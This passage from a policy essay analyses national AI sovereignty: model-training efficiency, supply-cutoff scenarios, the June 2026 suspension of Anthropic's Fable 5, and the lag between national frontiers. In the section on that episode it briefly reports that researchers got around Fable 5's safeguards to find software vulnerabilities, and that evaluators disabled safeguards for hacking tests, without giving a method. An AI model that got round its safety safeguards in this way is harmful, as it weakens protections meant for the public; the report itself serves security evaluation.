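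DeepSeek V3 is a good comparison because it is a similar model and its developers also used an 8-bit format. DeepSeek reported pre-training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion active weights, in 2.664 million chip-hours. That works out to 343 trillion operations per chip per second. DeepSeek used H800 chips, which have the same peak speed as the H200 for this work but slower links between them. Meta's Llama 3, which is easier to run efficiently, did better still by the 16-bit measure.

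| Run | Trillion operations per chip per second | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K1, planned | 384 | 39% | 19% |
| A.X K1, best result in tests | 302 | 31% | 15% |
| A.X K1, whole run | 196 | 20% | 10% |
| A.X K2, whole run | 524 | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3, whole run | 343 | 35% | 17% |
| Llama 3, largest model | 380–430 | 38–43% | 16-bit training |

SK Telecom based its planned rate on DeepSeek's published results but fell far short. DeepSeek got about 1.75 times as much useful work from each chip as SK Telecom did. The Korean engineers learned from published methods what was possible, but those methods weren't enough to bring their own cluster to that speed.

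The tests before and during the run are more encouraging. At first each chip performed only 95 trillion operations a second. The engineers found that the original way of dividing the model among the chips required more traffic between them than the network in their cloud environment could handle. Dividing the model differently raised the speed to 261 trillion, and other improvements raised it to 302 trillion. This is Lall's intermediate level, adapting a known technique to local conditions.

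The whole-run average is still a third lower than the best test result. Interruptions, slower early days and training on longer texts could each explain part of the shortfall. The counting method could too, because the rule of six operations per weight leaves out some of the work a model does on long texts. A difference of two or three percentage points between teams therefore means little, but the gap between SK Telecom and DeepSeek is too large to dismiss.

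### What changed with the second model

SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run of about 70 days on 512 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. Training 33 billion active weights on 8.2 trillion tokens took 1.62 × 10²⁴ operations, 11% fewer than for A.X K1. Each chip did about 2.7 times as much useful work as in the A.X K1 run. The B200's higher peak speed accounts for a factor of about 2.3, and the rest came from the team using the chips about 17% more efficiently.

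Even that may understate the progress. To save memory, A.X K2's engineers had the chips recalculate intermediate results instead of storing them. This adds roughly a third to the number of operations, and the calculation above doesn't count the extra operations as useful. The engineers had tested this trade-off and found it made training faster overall.

The second model is also much better, despite the smaller amount of computing. It scored 27.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, up from the first model's 8.3%, and 80.5% on a test of professional knowledge in Korean, up from 68.9%. Some of the reported gains depend on how SK Telecom ran the tests. On one test of long documents, A.X K1 scored 36 in its own report but 26 in the report on its successor, so a change in testing could account for up to a quarter of the successor's 40-point gain on that test.

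Foreign inputs also explain part of the improvement. Much of the new English training text came from a collection Nvidia had prepared, and stronger open models helped generate synthetic data. In reinforcement learning, a "strong external model" supplied reference answers for judging some of A.X K2's responses. SK Telecom also put more effort into post-training, so pre-training compute alone doesn't fully measure what went into the second model.

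A small experiment could separate these causes. SK Telecom already tests ideas on a model with 20 billion weights, of which 3 billion are active. Training it on 100 billion tokens takes about a thousandth of the computing that A.X K2 needed. The team could train four versions, one for each combination of old or new data with old or new methods. If the new methods helped even with the old data, the gain wouldn't be due to better data alone, though some of the methods might still be foreign.

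The best evidence of skill in the report is how SK Telecom's engineers fixed a failure in reinforcement learning, where one program generates answers and another updates the model's weights. The two programs rounded their 8-bit numbers differently, and after a while the model's rewards collapsed. A known correction didn't prevent it. The engineers then modified Nvidia's training software so that both programs used the same format, and training became stable.

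This problem came from a particular combination of new chips and existing software, so the team couldn't look up the answer in DeepSeek's 2024 paper. An inspector who wanted stronger evidence could ask for logs of several failures, including any the team never solved.

There is less evidence for SK Telecom on the other signs. Moving from the H200 to the B200 took some work, but both are Nvidia chips and use the same basic software. CNAS lists Rebellions, a Korean chip company, among the partners for A.X K1. Training even a medium-sized model on Rebellions' chips would be much stronger evidence, and would help reduce Korea's dependence on Nvidia. Kan and colleagues judge that Rebellions and its Korean rival FuriosaAI are still behind Nvidia and AMD in scale and software.

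Methods have so far spread mostly from China to Korea. SK Telecom's A.X K2 uses DeepSeek's methods for saving memory and processing long texts, an Alibaba technique that makes training more stable, and a reinforcement-learning method from MiniMax. This is good evidence of SK Telecom's absorptive capacity, because it had to understand the techniques well enough to combine them. It is even better evidence of the Chinese companies' capacity, because a foreign competitor chose to build on their methods. SK Telecom also added a more efficient way to train the part of the model that selects which text to process, but it published this only in August 2026, so other laboratories have had little time to adopt it.

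### Can AI agents supply the missing skill?

All of these signs depend on the assumption that skill belongs to people. In 2019 Gilli and Gilli wrote that AI could complement human creativity and intuition but not substitute for them. That is no longer a safe assumption for engineering, because AI agents can write, test and debug large programs with little help. A small team could ask an agent to find out why a training run was failing, work that used to require people with years of experience.

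Cohen and Levinthal doubted that companies could buy absorptive capacity by hiring staff or consultants, because newcomers had to learn a company's procedures, needs and relationships. Other researchers had found that this took a long time. The objection is weaker for AI agents, which can process a team's entire code and training logs in minutes. But someone still has to choose the goal and notice when a plausible answer is wrong, and that takes some of the same expertise.

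AI also complicates MacKenzie and Spinardi's distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Nobody can put the skill in a model's weights into words, but anyone with the file can copy it. A country could therefore import a good deal of engineering skill without sending hundreds of people abroad as Brazil did.

A team that relies on another company's model could suddenly lose much of its skill if it lost access. Kan and colleagues report that the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Fable 5 and that OpenAI's releases of GPT 5.6 and Astra faced similar delays. They think it plausible that both companies will eventually stop offering outside access to their most capable models. An open-weight agent on the team's own machines would keep working, though it would gradually fall behind newer ones.

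Skill that depends on access to a foreign model shouldn't count as absorbed, just as a fighter's imported engine doesn't count as domestic, though it is useful while the access lasts. Evaluators can measure this dependence by giving a team the same task with different AI agents and with none. In an invented example, engineers need 50 hours to repair a broken training run by themselves, 10 hours with an open-weight agent and 5 hours with the best foreign one. Losing the foreign agent would halve their speed, a withholding loss of 50%. Losing both agents would cut it by 90%.

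This also affects how to interpret the other signs. If a team of 30 completes a large run, its published results would look much the same whether the team is exceptionally good or has excellent agents. Agents don't necessarily narrow the gap with the leading companies, because they help those companies too, and those companies can use their own newest models before anyone else.

Relying on agents could also slow learning. Cohen and Levinthal cite psychological research showing that people learn to solve problems through a lot of practice, and that if they stop too early, they can apply little of what they learned to other problems. If an agent fixes every failure, a team may complete several large runs without getting that practice. A government that pays for the runs could ask the engineers to explain a recent failure and repair a similar one without the agent.

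## What still works when a foreign supplier stops

The denial test assesses what a country could still run, replace and improve if foreign suppliers stopped. A small example is taking away an engineering team's foreign AI agent and timing the next repair. The test covers a whole system, whereas the withholding loss described earlier covers one input over one period. It needs three periods because different parts of the system fail at different times.

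### Three horizons

The shortest horizon is the first day after a supplier stops. Customers can lose access within hours to a hosted model, which runs on the developer's machines and is used over the internet. An accelerator in a local data centre keeps working after Nvidia stops selling to the country, although some of the software around it may need a licence renewal.

Over two years, chips and network switches break and foreign technicians' contracts run out. How much the country can repair or replace depends on spare parts, other suppliers and local skill. Over the longest horizon, the country needs a next generation of systems, and its ability to develop them depends mostly on know-how.

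The result also depends on who stops and what they withhold. One company leaving the market is a much smaller problem than a government banning exports by all its companies, and a ban on new sales is milder than one that also covers updates and remote support. The table covers the harshest case, in which every foreign company withholds everything it supplies. The entries are rough judgements, since nobody has run the test on these systems.

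| System | Tomorrow | Over two years | Next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital using a foreign hosted model | Stops | Needs a different model | Nothing of its own |
| Ministry running Llama on its own servers | Runs | Runs on fewer chips | Can adapt the model, but not replace it |
| Abu Dhabi's Oracle-operated cloud | Runs if local staff can take over | Probably shrinks | Needs foreign chips and cloud software |
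| SK Telecom's A.X K2 | Runs | Team can train again on the chips it has | Korean model, but probably no Korean chip to train it on |
| Huawei's Ascend chips | Chips in use keep running | Output depends on memory | Depends on Chinese memory and ageing Dutch machines |

A country can recover from losing a foreign supplier in the long run and still be badly disrupted at first. South Korea could train another model, but a Korean hospital that relied on a hosted American one could lose it overnight.

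### The order of 12 June 2026

The US government carried out part of this test by accident in June 2026, after Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations for defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities.

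At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter required a licence before any export or transfer of the two models to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The department had often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

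It was also the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to an AI model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A customer with employees in Canada soon sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

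Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, compared what the bypass made possible to a cyber weapon, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. If so, the order took a defensive tool away from allied banks and hospitals, while attackers could still get that exploit from other models.

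On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. The exemption restored access for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department withdrew all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, and Anthropic promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible.

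Anthropic added a filter to the model before restoring access. The filter blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also stops more harmless coding requests than before. Customers of a hosted model get whichever version the supplier chooses to run, and they can't keep the old one.

### How hard a test it was

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that companies using Anthropic's models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else. Ordinary continuity plans hadn't covered this because they prepare for technical failures. Anthropic's machines were working normally, but it could not legally serve its foreign customers.

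Christakis argues convincingly in *The Anthropic episode* that the order was not aimed at Europe, though many European politicians called it a kill switch that was. Americans lost the models too, and officials had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw them voluntarily for all users. The rule about nationality probably came from export-control law, the quickest legal tool available. Knowing the motive helps in estimating how likely another order is, but it matters less to the denial test, because a French hospital would have lost the same model either way.

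The order was a mild test of dependence, though, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and most customers could go back to what they had used the week before. It probably did the most harm to customers that had already built the model into their work. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns in particular about software that adopts the latest model automatically. An order covering all of Anthropic's models, or every American developer's, would have done far more damage.

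The order also did not affect chips or downloaded weights. No data centre lost a shipment or a repair contract. Rozenshtein notes that the weights of a hosted model never leave the company's servers, which is why one letter was enough to cut off access. The government has no comparable way to switch off a copy of Llama on a ministry's own machines. The episode is therefore good evidence about hosted models over the shortest horizon, but almost no evidence about chips or downloaded weights.

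### Three weapons that lost a supplier

Weapons provide much longer tests. In 2009 Turkey's head of defence procurement said the country's new tank, the Altay, would use only Turkish resources. The next year its developer ordered the engine and transmission from two German companies, MTU and Renk. Turkey signed a contract for mass production in November 2018, but a German arms embargo over Turkey's role in the Syrian war blocked both parts. Turkey asked Mitsubishi Heavy Industries for help, but the company declined.

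In 2021 the manufacturer, BMC, turned to a South Korean engine and transmission. The Korean transmission contained a German control unit, so Korean officials had to look for a company that could replace that too. Mass production began in September 2025, almost seven years after the contract. The embargo wasn't the only cause of the delay, since BMC had also taken over the project from another company and revised the design. But the first tanks still had Korean engines and transmissions, although Turkey had decided to develop its own in December 2010.

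The United States can veto exports of Turkey's T129 attack helicopter because of the engine's design, even though Turkish factories make about 95% of the helicopter's parts and a Turkish company builds the engine under licence. In 2018 Pakistan agreed to buy 30 of the helicopters for $1.5 billion, but the US government refused the export licence for the engines. Pakistan twice gave Turkey more time and then moved towards a Chinese helicopter. Turkey lost one large customer, but the rest of the programme continued, with Turkey's own forces still flying the T129 and the Philippines receiving six. A Turkish replacement engine first flew in April 2023, six years after work on it began.

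The T129 helicopter shows that two indicators from earlier sections, high domestic content and licensed production of a critical subsystem, do not guarantee control. Turkey had both, but the owner of the engine design could still decide who bought the helicopter.

Iran had received 79 American F-14 fighters by the time of the 1979 revolution, which ended American supplies of parts and technical help. In September 1980, at the start of the war with Iraq, about 60 of them took part in one large operation, and F-14s shot down a number of Iraqi aircraft that month. Iran later kept some flying by stripping parts from others, buying parts secretly and making some itself. It still has F-14s in service, although outsiders know little about how many can fly. Iran passed the test on the shortest horizon and partly passed on the middle one, but it failed on the longest because it has never built a comparable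 fighter.

### Two years without new chips

Accelerators can also outlast their supplier's support, but they lose their value much faster than fighters do. Suppose a country can buy no new accelerators and loses a share f of those it has each year, while everyone else's computing capacity grows by a factor of g a year. After t years,

share of chips still working = (1 − f)ᵗ

relative standing = ((1 − f) / g)ᵗ

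Relative standing is the ratio of the country's capacity to everyone else's, set to 1 at the start. If 7% of the country's chips fail each year, 86% (0.93²) still work after two years. If capacity elsewhere grows 2.5-fold a year, it reaches 6.25 times its starting level in the same period. The country's relative standing is then 0.86 / 6.25, or about 14% of its starting value. At these rates, it halves in a little over eight months.

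Both rates are assumptions. The calculation also assumes that the cut-off is complete from the first day and that the country makes no accelerators and can neither smuggle them in nor rent them abroad. It counts only accelerators, although one broken network switch with no spare can leave many working accelerators idle.

The result depends mostly on growth elsewhere. If capacity elsewhere grew 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, relative standing after two years would be 38% instead of 14%. The failure rate matters much less. If 20% of chips failed each year and growth elsewhere stayed at 2.5-fold, relative standing would be 10%.

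Making some chips domestically helps less than one might expect. If the country made enough chips each year to add a quarter of its original stock, it would have about 35% more computing power after two years, but its relative standing would still have dropped to 22%.

The 86% and the 14% measure different things. With 86% of its chips, SK Telecom's team could repeat its 70-day training run for A.X K2 in about 81 days. It could probably train a much better model, because training methods improve. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months, or three times in two years. If the team kept up with the new methods, its remaining chips could then do what would have taken almost seven times the original stock (8 × 0.86). Competitors would have new chips as well as the better algorithms, so after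 a two-year cut-off a country could have much better AI than before and still be much further from the frontier.

### Hedges against refusal

**Downloaded weights** are the cheapest protection for a service that has to keep running. At one byte each, Kimi K3's weights take up 2.8 terabytes, so storing a copy costs very little, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked accelerators to run the model. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep both the weights and enough machines to serve them, and to practise switching to them. They estimate that such a system would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

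How much a country would lose by falling back on an open model depends on the task. British and American government evaluators tested the open model Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. It completed 17 steps on average, 40% fewer than the 28.5 completed by the leading American models. But it finished the whole attack in only one attempt out of ten, about 85% less often than the best American models, which finished it in six or seven. The evaluators had turned off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would lose less than this. For summarising documents, the loss may be close to zero.

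A country that stores its own copy of an open model can keep using it despite almost any sudden foreign ban, but it could still lose access to later versions and to copies on someone else's cloud. CEPA, a Washington think tank, overstates this advantage when it argues that open models are attractive because no country can suddenly ban their use. In July 2026 the US government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models. A country that relied on an American service and kept Chinese open models on American clouds as a fallback could have lost both because of US government decisions.

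**Stockpiles** work well against breakdowns. If 7% of chips fail each year, spares equal to 14% of the fleet would keep it at full size for two years, provided the spares don't deteriorate in storage. But maintaining the country's position relative to others would take more than six times its original stock by the end of the second year, which no government could sensibly buy in advance. Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory also helped only temporarily.

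**Having several suppliers** helps only if different people decide whether each one stops. If two suppliers each have a 10% chance of stopping in a given year and their decisions are independent, the chance of losing both is 1%. If one government decides for both, the chance of losing both could be as high as 10%. While Fable 5 was unavailable, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 Sol model to only about 20 organisations that the White House had approved, according to the law firm Steptoe. A customer of both companies would still have had their older models, but not the best model from either. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend using suppliers in different countries and having an open model at home. A buyer also has to check the suppliers' own suppliers, as the Altay's Korean transmission shows.

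**Counter-leverage** is the ability to hurt a supplier that refuses. The Netherlands has it through ASML, Taiwan through TSMC, and South Korea through its memory makers, but most countries with sovereign AI projects have no equivalent. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest using such strengths to negotiate guarantees of continued access before a crisis. This is more promising than retaliating during one, because a supplier can cut off access to a hosted model in an evening, while a shortage of memory or lithography machines takes months to affect an American company.

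Even customers without such leverage can hurt a supplier by leaving. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that the June order may push countries towards Chinese AI. Satellite navigation offers a precedent. The United States deliberately degraded civilian GPS signals until 2000 and could still deny the service afterwards. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. But building Galileo took many years, so the threat of leaving does little to help a country that needs a replacement model right away.

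### Is a total cut-off too unlikely to matter?

Critics can fairly object that a complete cut-off is the wrong standard. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, and the June order lasted less than three weeks. Preparing for the loss of every foreign supplier would cost a government a great deal of money for an event that may never happen, and would probably leave it with worse AI in the meantime.

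Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works. They also note that a US executive order in the same month created a process for reviewing frontier models before release. Both points make further restrictions quite likely, but one episode is little evidence of how likely a total cut-off is. Nearly all the refusals in this section were partial. Germany withheld an engine and a transmission, the United States blocked one export customer, and the June order covered two models.

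The denial test can take this into account if analysts run it on several scenarios and estimate how likely each one is. Suppose a tax agency would lose $400 million if its hosted model disappeared for a month, and there is a 5% chance of that each year. The expected loss is $20 million a year. A fallback that prevents three-quarters of the damage is worth up to $15 million a year, which may well justify a stored open model with a few racks of accelerators but would not, for this purpose, justify a national chip factory.

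The threat of a cut-off can also affect a country, even if the cut-off never happens. The Emirati government already has to consider whether G42 should become an American company to keep its access to chips. It would be in a stronger position if its data centres could operate for two years without new chips.

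## How fast countries close the gap

A country may buy all the chips it can afford and improve its AI, yet still fall further behind. Anyone forecasting that a country will "catch up" therefore has to specify what it will catch up with.

### Three targets

A country might aim for a fixed level, such as a model as good as today's best. It might instead aim for a constant lag, such as staying a year behind the leader, or for parity, which means matching the leader's current best model. A hospital that wants reliable translation needs a fixed level of capability. South Korea's 95% target is close to parity.

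Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why the fixed level gets easier. They write a model's performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here, i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts the money into operations, and f_a converts the operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. As a result, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys a better model each year, which helps the leaders as well as everyone else (the performance effect).

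The cost of training a model to a given level of performance has fallen quickly. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of nearly four each year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price.

We can use this model to compare the budgets for the three targets. Suppose the leader's spending on its largest training run grows by a factor of s each year, and the cost of any given performance falls by a factor of e. A country that is L years behind has to train a model now that the leader trained L years ago, when the leader was spending less. The same model has also become cheaper since then. So

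country's budget / leader's budget = 1 / (s × e)^L

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of frontier training grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, and 2.5 is a reasonable middle value. If better algorithms halve the necessary compute every eight months and chips double in operations per dollar every two years, the cost of reaching a given capability falls each year by a factor of 2.8 × 1.4, or about 4. Then s × e is 2.5 × 4 = 10, so each year of lag divides the necessary budget by ten. The table assumes the leader spends $1 billion this year.

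| Target | This year | Next year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match this year's best model | $1,000 million | $250 million | $63 million |
| Stay one year behind | $100 million | $250 million | $625 million |
| Match the leader | $1,000 million | $2,500 million | $6,250 million |

A country that keeps its budget flat will train better models every year, but under these assumptions its lag will grow by almost five months a year. To keep the lag constant, it has to increase its spending as fast as the leader does.

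The gap can also close because the leaders slow down. Open models first roughly caught up in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 almost matched OpenAI's GPT-4o. The research firm SemiAnalysis says this happened mostly because OpenAI had spent that period making GPT-4's successors cheaper and faster instead of smarter.

Pilz and colleagues add that the lead eventually stops mattering on tasks with a performance ceiling. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so later leaders had little to gain. But in zero-sum competition, such as algorithmic trading, even a small lead can decide who wins. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), a summary of an expert workshop, notes that governments often haven't decided which of their uses need frontier AI and which need only "good enough" AI. Until they do, they can't know which level of AI to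 pay for.

### Turning a score gap into months

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's scale for comparing models, which combines scores from many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The best available score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, according to Epoch AI. The simplest conversion into time is

lag = score gap / frontier's annual rise

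A gap of 7 points is therefore six months. If the frontier's pace doubled to 28 points a year, the same gap would be three months. Before reasoning models, the frontier rose by 6 points a year, so the gap would have been 14 months.

Percentages are as misleading here as they were for South Korea's 95% target. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that the best Chinese models have narrowed the gap to about 3%. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on the ECI when it was released in July 2026, and the leader at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5, so the gap was also about 3%. At a rate of 14 points a year, that 5.2-point gap is 4.4 months, which is longer than 3% suggests.

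A second method measures the gap from the date a model first reached the follower's score. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first to pass Kimi K3's score, on 5 March 2026, 4.4 months before Kimi K3 came out. The two methods agree here because the frontier had been rising at close to its usual pace.

Both results are less precise than they look. Epoch AI's 90% range for Kimi K3 is 154.7 to 159.7, which means a lag of three to seven months. The frontier also moves in steps, so a small change in score can change the lag a lot. The French model Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 0.2 points less than OpenAI's o1 model of December 2024, which gives it a lag of 16 months. If it had scored 0.2 points more, the lag would have been 13 months.

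The lag is harder to estimate when the frontier is nearly flat. For example, Mistral Large 2 came out in July 2024, and its range of plausible scores is consistent with a lag of anywhere from one to 16 months.

### The latest measured lags

The table applies the second method to Epoch AI's scores from 1 September 2026. The last column gives estimates from the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which uses its own tests.

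| Model | Released | ECI score | First model at that level | Lag | CAISI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5 | 8.5 months | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 7 months | 6 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 months | cyber tests only |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 142.5 | o1 | 16 months | none |

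CAISI (2026) directly estimated the eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model similar to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which gives the six-month lag. The two sets of estimates are reassuringly close. But Chinese models from Alibaba had reached the same levels about a month before DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, so China's lag was a little shorter than the table shows.

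Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Kimi K3's gap is therefore within that range, near the minimum.

Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat both models in tests of front-end coding, which means building the part of a website that users see. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But the rank doesn't show how long ago the two leaders passed Kimi K3's level, and front-end coding tests don't measure general capability.

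Open-weight models are a separate category, although the best ones are mostly Chinese. Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points between January and late May 2026. At the usual pace, 8 points would be almost seven months. The four-month figure is lower mainly because the test counts an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is clearly better. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months. Its earlier estimate, for 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

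For hacking skills alone, however, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the gap between open and closed models is shrinking. It estimates that recent open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025 (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). The gap was somewhat larger on long attacks than on narrow tasks.

Mistral's best score rose by about 7 points between May 2025 and April 2026, but the frontier rose by almost 15, and Mistral's lag doubled from about eight months to 16. Mistral doesn't represent all of Europe, and much of Google's work on Gemini happens in London, but no other European developer on Epoch AI's list comes close to Mistral.

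Epoch AI doesn't list any Korean model, and we can't convert Motif 3's 16-point gap to the leader on the Artificial Analysis index into months without that index's history. But Motif 3 outscored Mistral's models on the index. If it would also rank above Mistral Medium 3.5 on the ECI, its lag in August was under 20 months, because the frontier had reached Mistral's level 20 months earlier. Motif 3 was probably still well behind Kimi K3.

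### Why the true lag may be longer

**Benchmark tuning.** Developers can train for well-known public tests, so private tests are more trustworthy. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on GPQA, a public set of hard science questions, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a private CAISI test that involves rewriting programs in another language, it scored 42%, against 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5. Tuning may not explain all of this contrast, because GPQA scores are close to the maximum, which leaves little room for models to differ. GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, placed its coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would mean a lag of two months at most.

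Developers also choose which results to publish. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, and beat Fable 5 on 12. But Kimi K3 scores slightly below Opus 4.8 on the ECI.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, makes the model better, so its higher score is accurate. But its lag doesn't show how long the developer would have needed alone. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and argues that Kimi K3's poor results on hacking tests support the accusation. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in those tests Kimi K3 gained full control of the target program in none of 41 tasks, while the best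 models did so in an average of 20. Distillation might well leave gaps like this, but so might a shortage of compute or a decision to concentrate on other skills.

If distillation partly explains China's position, a crackdown on it should lengthen the lag. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) lists such a crackdown among the reasons Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

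Measuring lag against public models leaves out the extra lead from unreleased ones. Epoch AI's list includes Fable 5 but not the restricted Mythos 5. An earlier Mythos model scored 57% on CAISI's test of writing software exploits, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8 and 21% for GLM-5.2. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, so the size of the bias depends on which country's developers hold back more.

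A benchmark tests one copy of a model, but a country's AI capacity also depends on how many copies it can run. Kimi K3 costs about as much per task as GPT-5.6 Sol, $0.94 against $1.04, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). But the United States has 72% of the world's compute and China has 10%, so the United States could run roughly seven times as many copies of an equally demanding model. Pilz and colleagues expect the ability to run more copies to help leaders defend themselves against weaker models even after performance stops improving.

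Some errors make the lag look longer than it is. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5–10% lower before it used a prompt from Z.ai, so an evaluator who doesn't know a foreign model well can underrate it. The gap on hacking tests is also smaller for ordinary customers, who can't turn off the American models' safeguards. Overall, though, the biases probably make the published lags too short.

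### What older technologies suggest

Forecasters often start from a base rate, or how often or how quickly similar things happened before. The best-known figures for technology come from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though the lag was much shorter for newer technologies. Differences in adoption explained at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

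The 45-year average is almost useless for AI models, because Comin and Hobijn measured when countries began using a technology, and someone in Kenya can use a hosted American model on the day it comes out. The average also includes railways and electricity, which every country had to build physically. It suits data centres and power supplies better, although adoption has long been getting faster, which suggests that 45 years is far too long for those as well. It doesn't measure how long a country takes to make a technology itself. Japan, for example, took 17 years to get from its F-15 licence to the first flight of the F-2.

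A later finding applies better to AI. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries have been catching up in how soon they get new technologies, but falling further behind in how intensively they use them. AI could easily follow the same pattern. Every country might get access in the same week, but only a few might use it in most of their companies and hospitals.

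In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that this second stage matters more for national power. General-purpose technologies such as electricity raise productivity only when many industries adopt them, which can take decades. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers and spread machine tools across its industries. The American economy pulled ahead. Japan led in important parts of electronics in the 1980s, while the United States spread computing more widely. By Ding's measures, China is much better at inventing technologies than at spreading them.

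If Ding is right, a country whose hospitals and factories all use a 16-month-old model could gain more than one with a newer model that few people use. The lag in training models would then be a poor guide to economic growth, and there would be a stronger case for spending on ordinary engineers who can install and maintain AI systems.

AI may differ from electricity in two ways that weaken Ding's argument. AI agents can do some of the work of installing and adapting software, so a country may need fewer trained engineers to spread the technology. AI can also speed up research on AI itself, far more than electricity could speed up research in electrical engineering, so an early lead could grow instead of shrinking. The argument therefore applies better to ordinary business uses than to cyber defence or AI research, where being a few months behind may be a serious disadvantage.

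The ECI's record gives a base rate for parity. No Chinese model led the index in 2023, 2024 or 2025. A standard rule of thumb for events that have never happened, (0 + 1) / (3 + 2), gives a 20% chance of one leading in the following year. This estimate ignores what is known about chips and budgets, but a forecaster who gives a much higher figure, such as 80%, should have a strong reason.

### A forecast for a middle power

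Consider a country like South Korea that wants to train its own model. Suppose it has 10,000 accelerators for the job and the leader has 200,000 of the same type. With each year of lag worth a factor of ten in effective compute, as above, its lag in years is

L = log₁₀(C) + log₁₀(1/u) + 0.45d

C is the leader's chips divided by the country's. The other two terms depend on the country's staff: u is how much useful work they get from each chip compared with the leader's staff, and d is how many years old their methods are. The 0.45 is log₁₀ 2.8, because methods improve 2.8-fold a year.

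SK Telecom got about 57% as much useful work from each chip as DeepSeek did, so u is 0.57. If the methods are six months old, the lag today is 1.30 + 0.24 + 0.23 = 1.77 years, or about 21 months.

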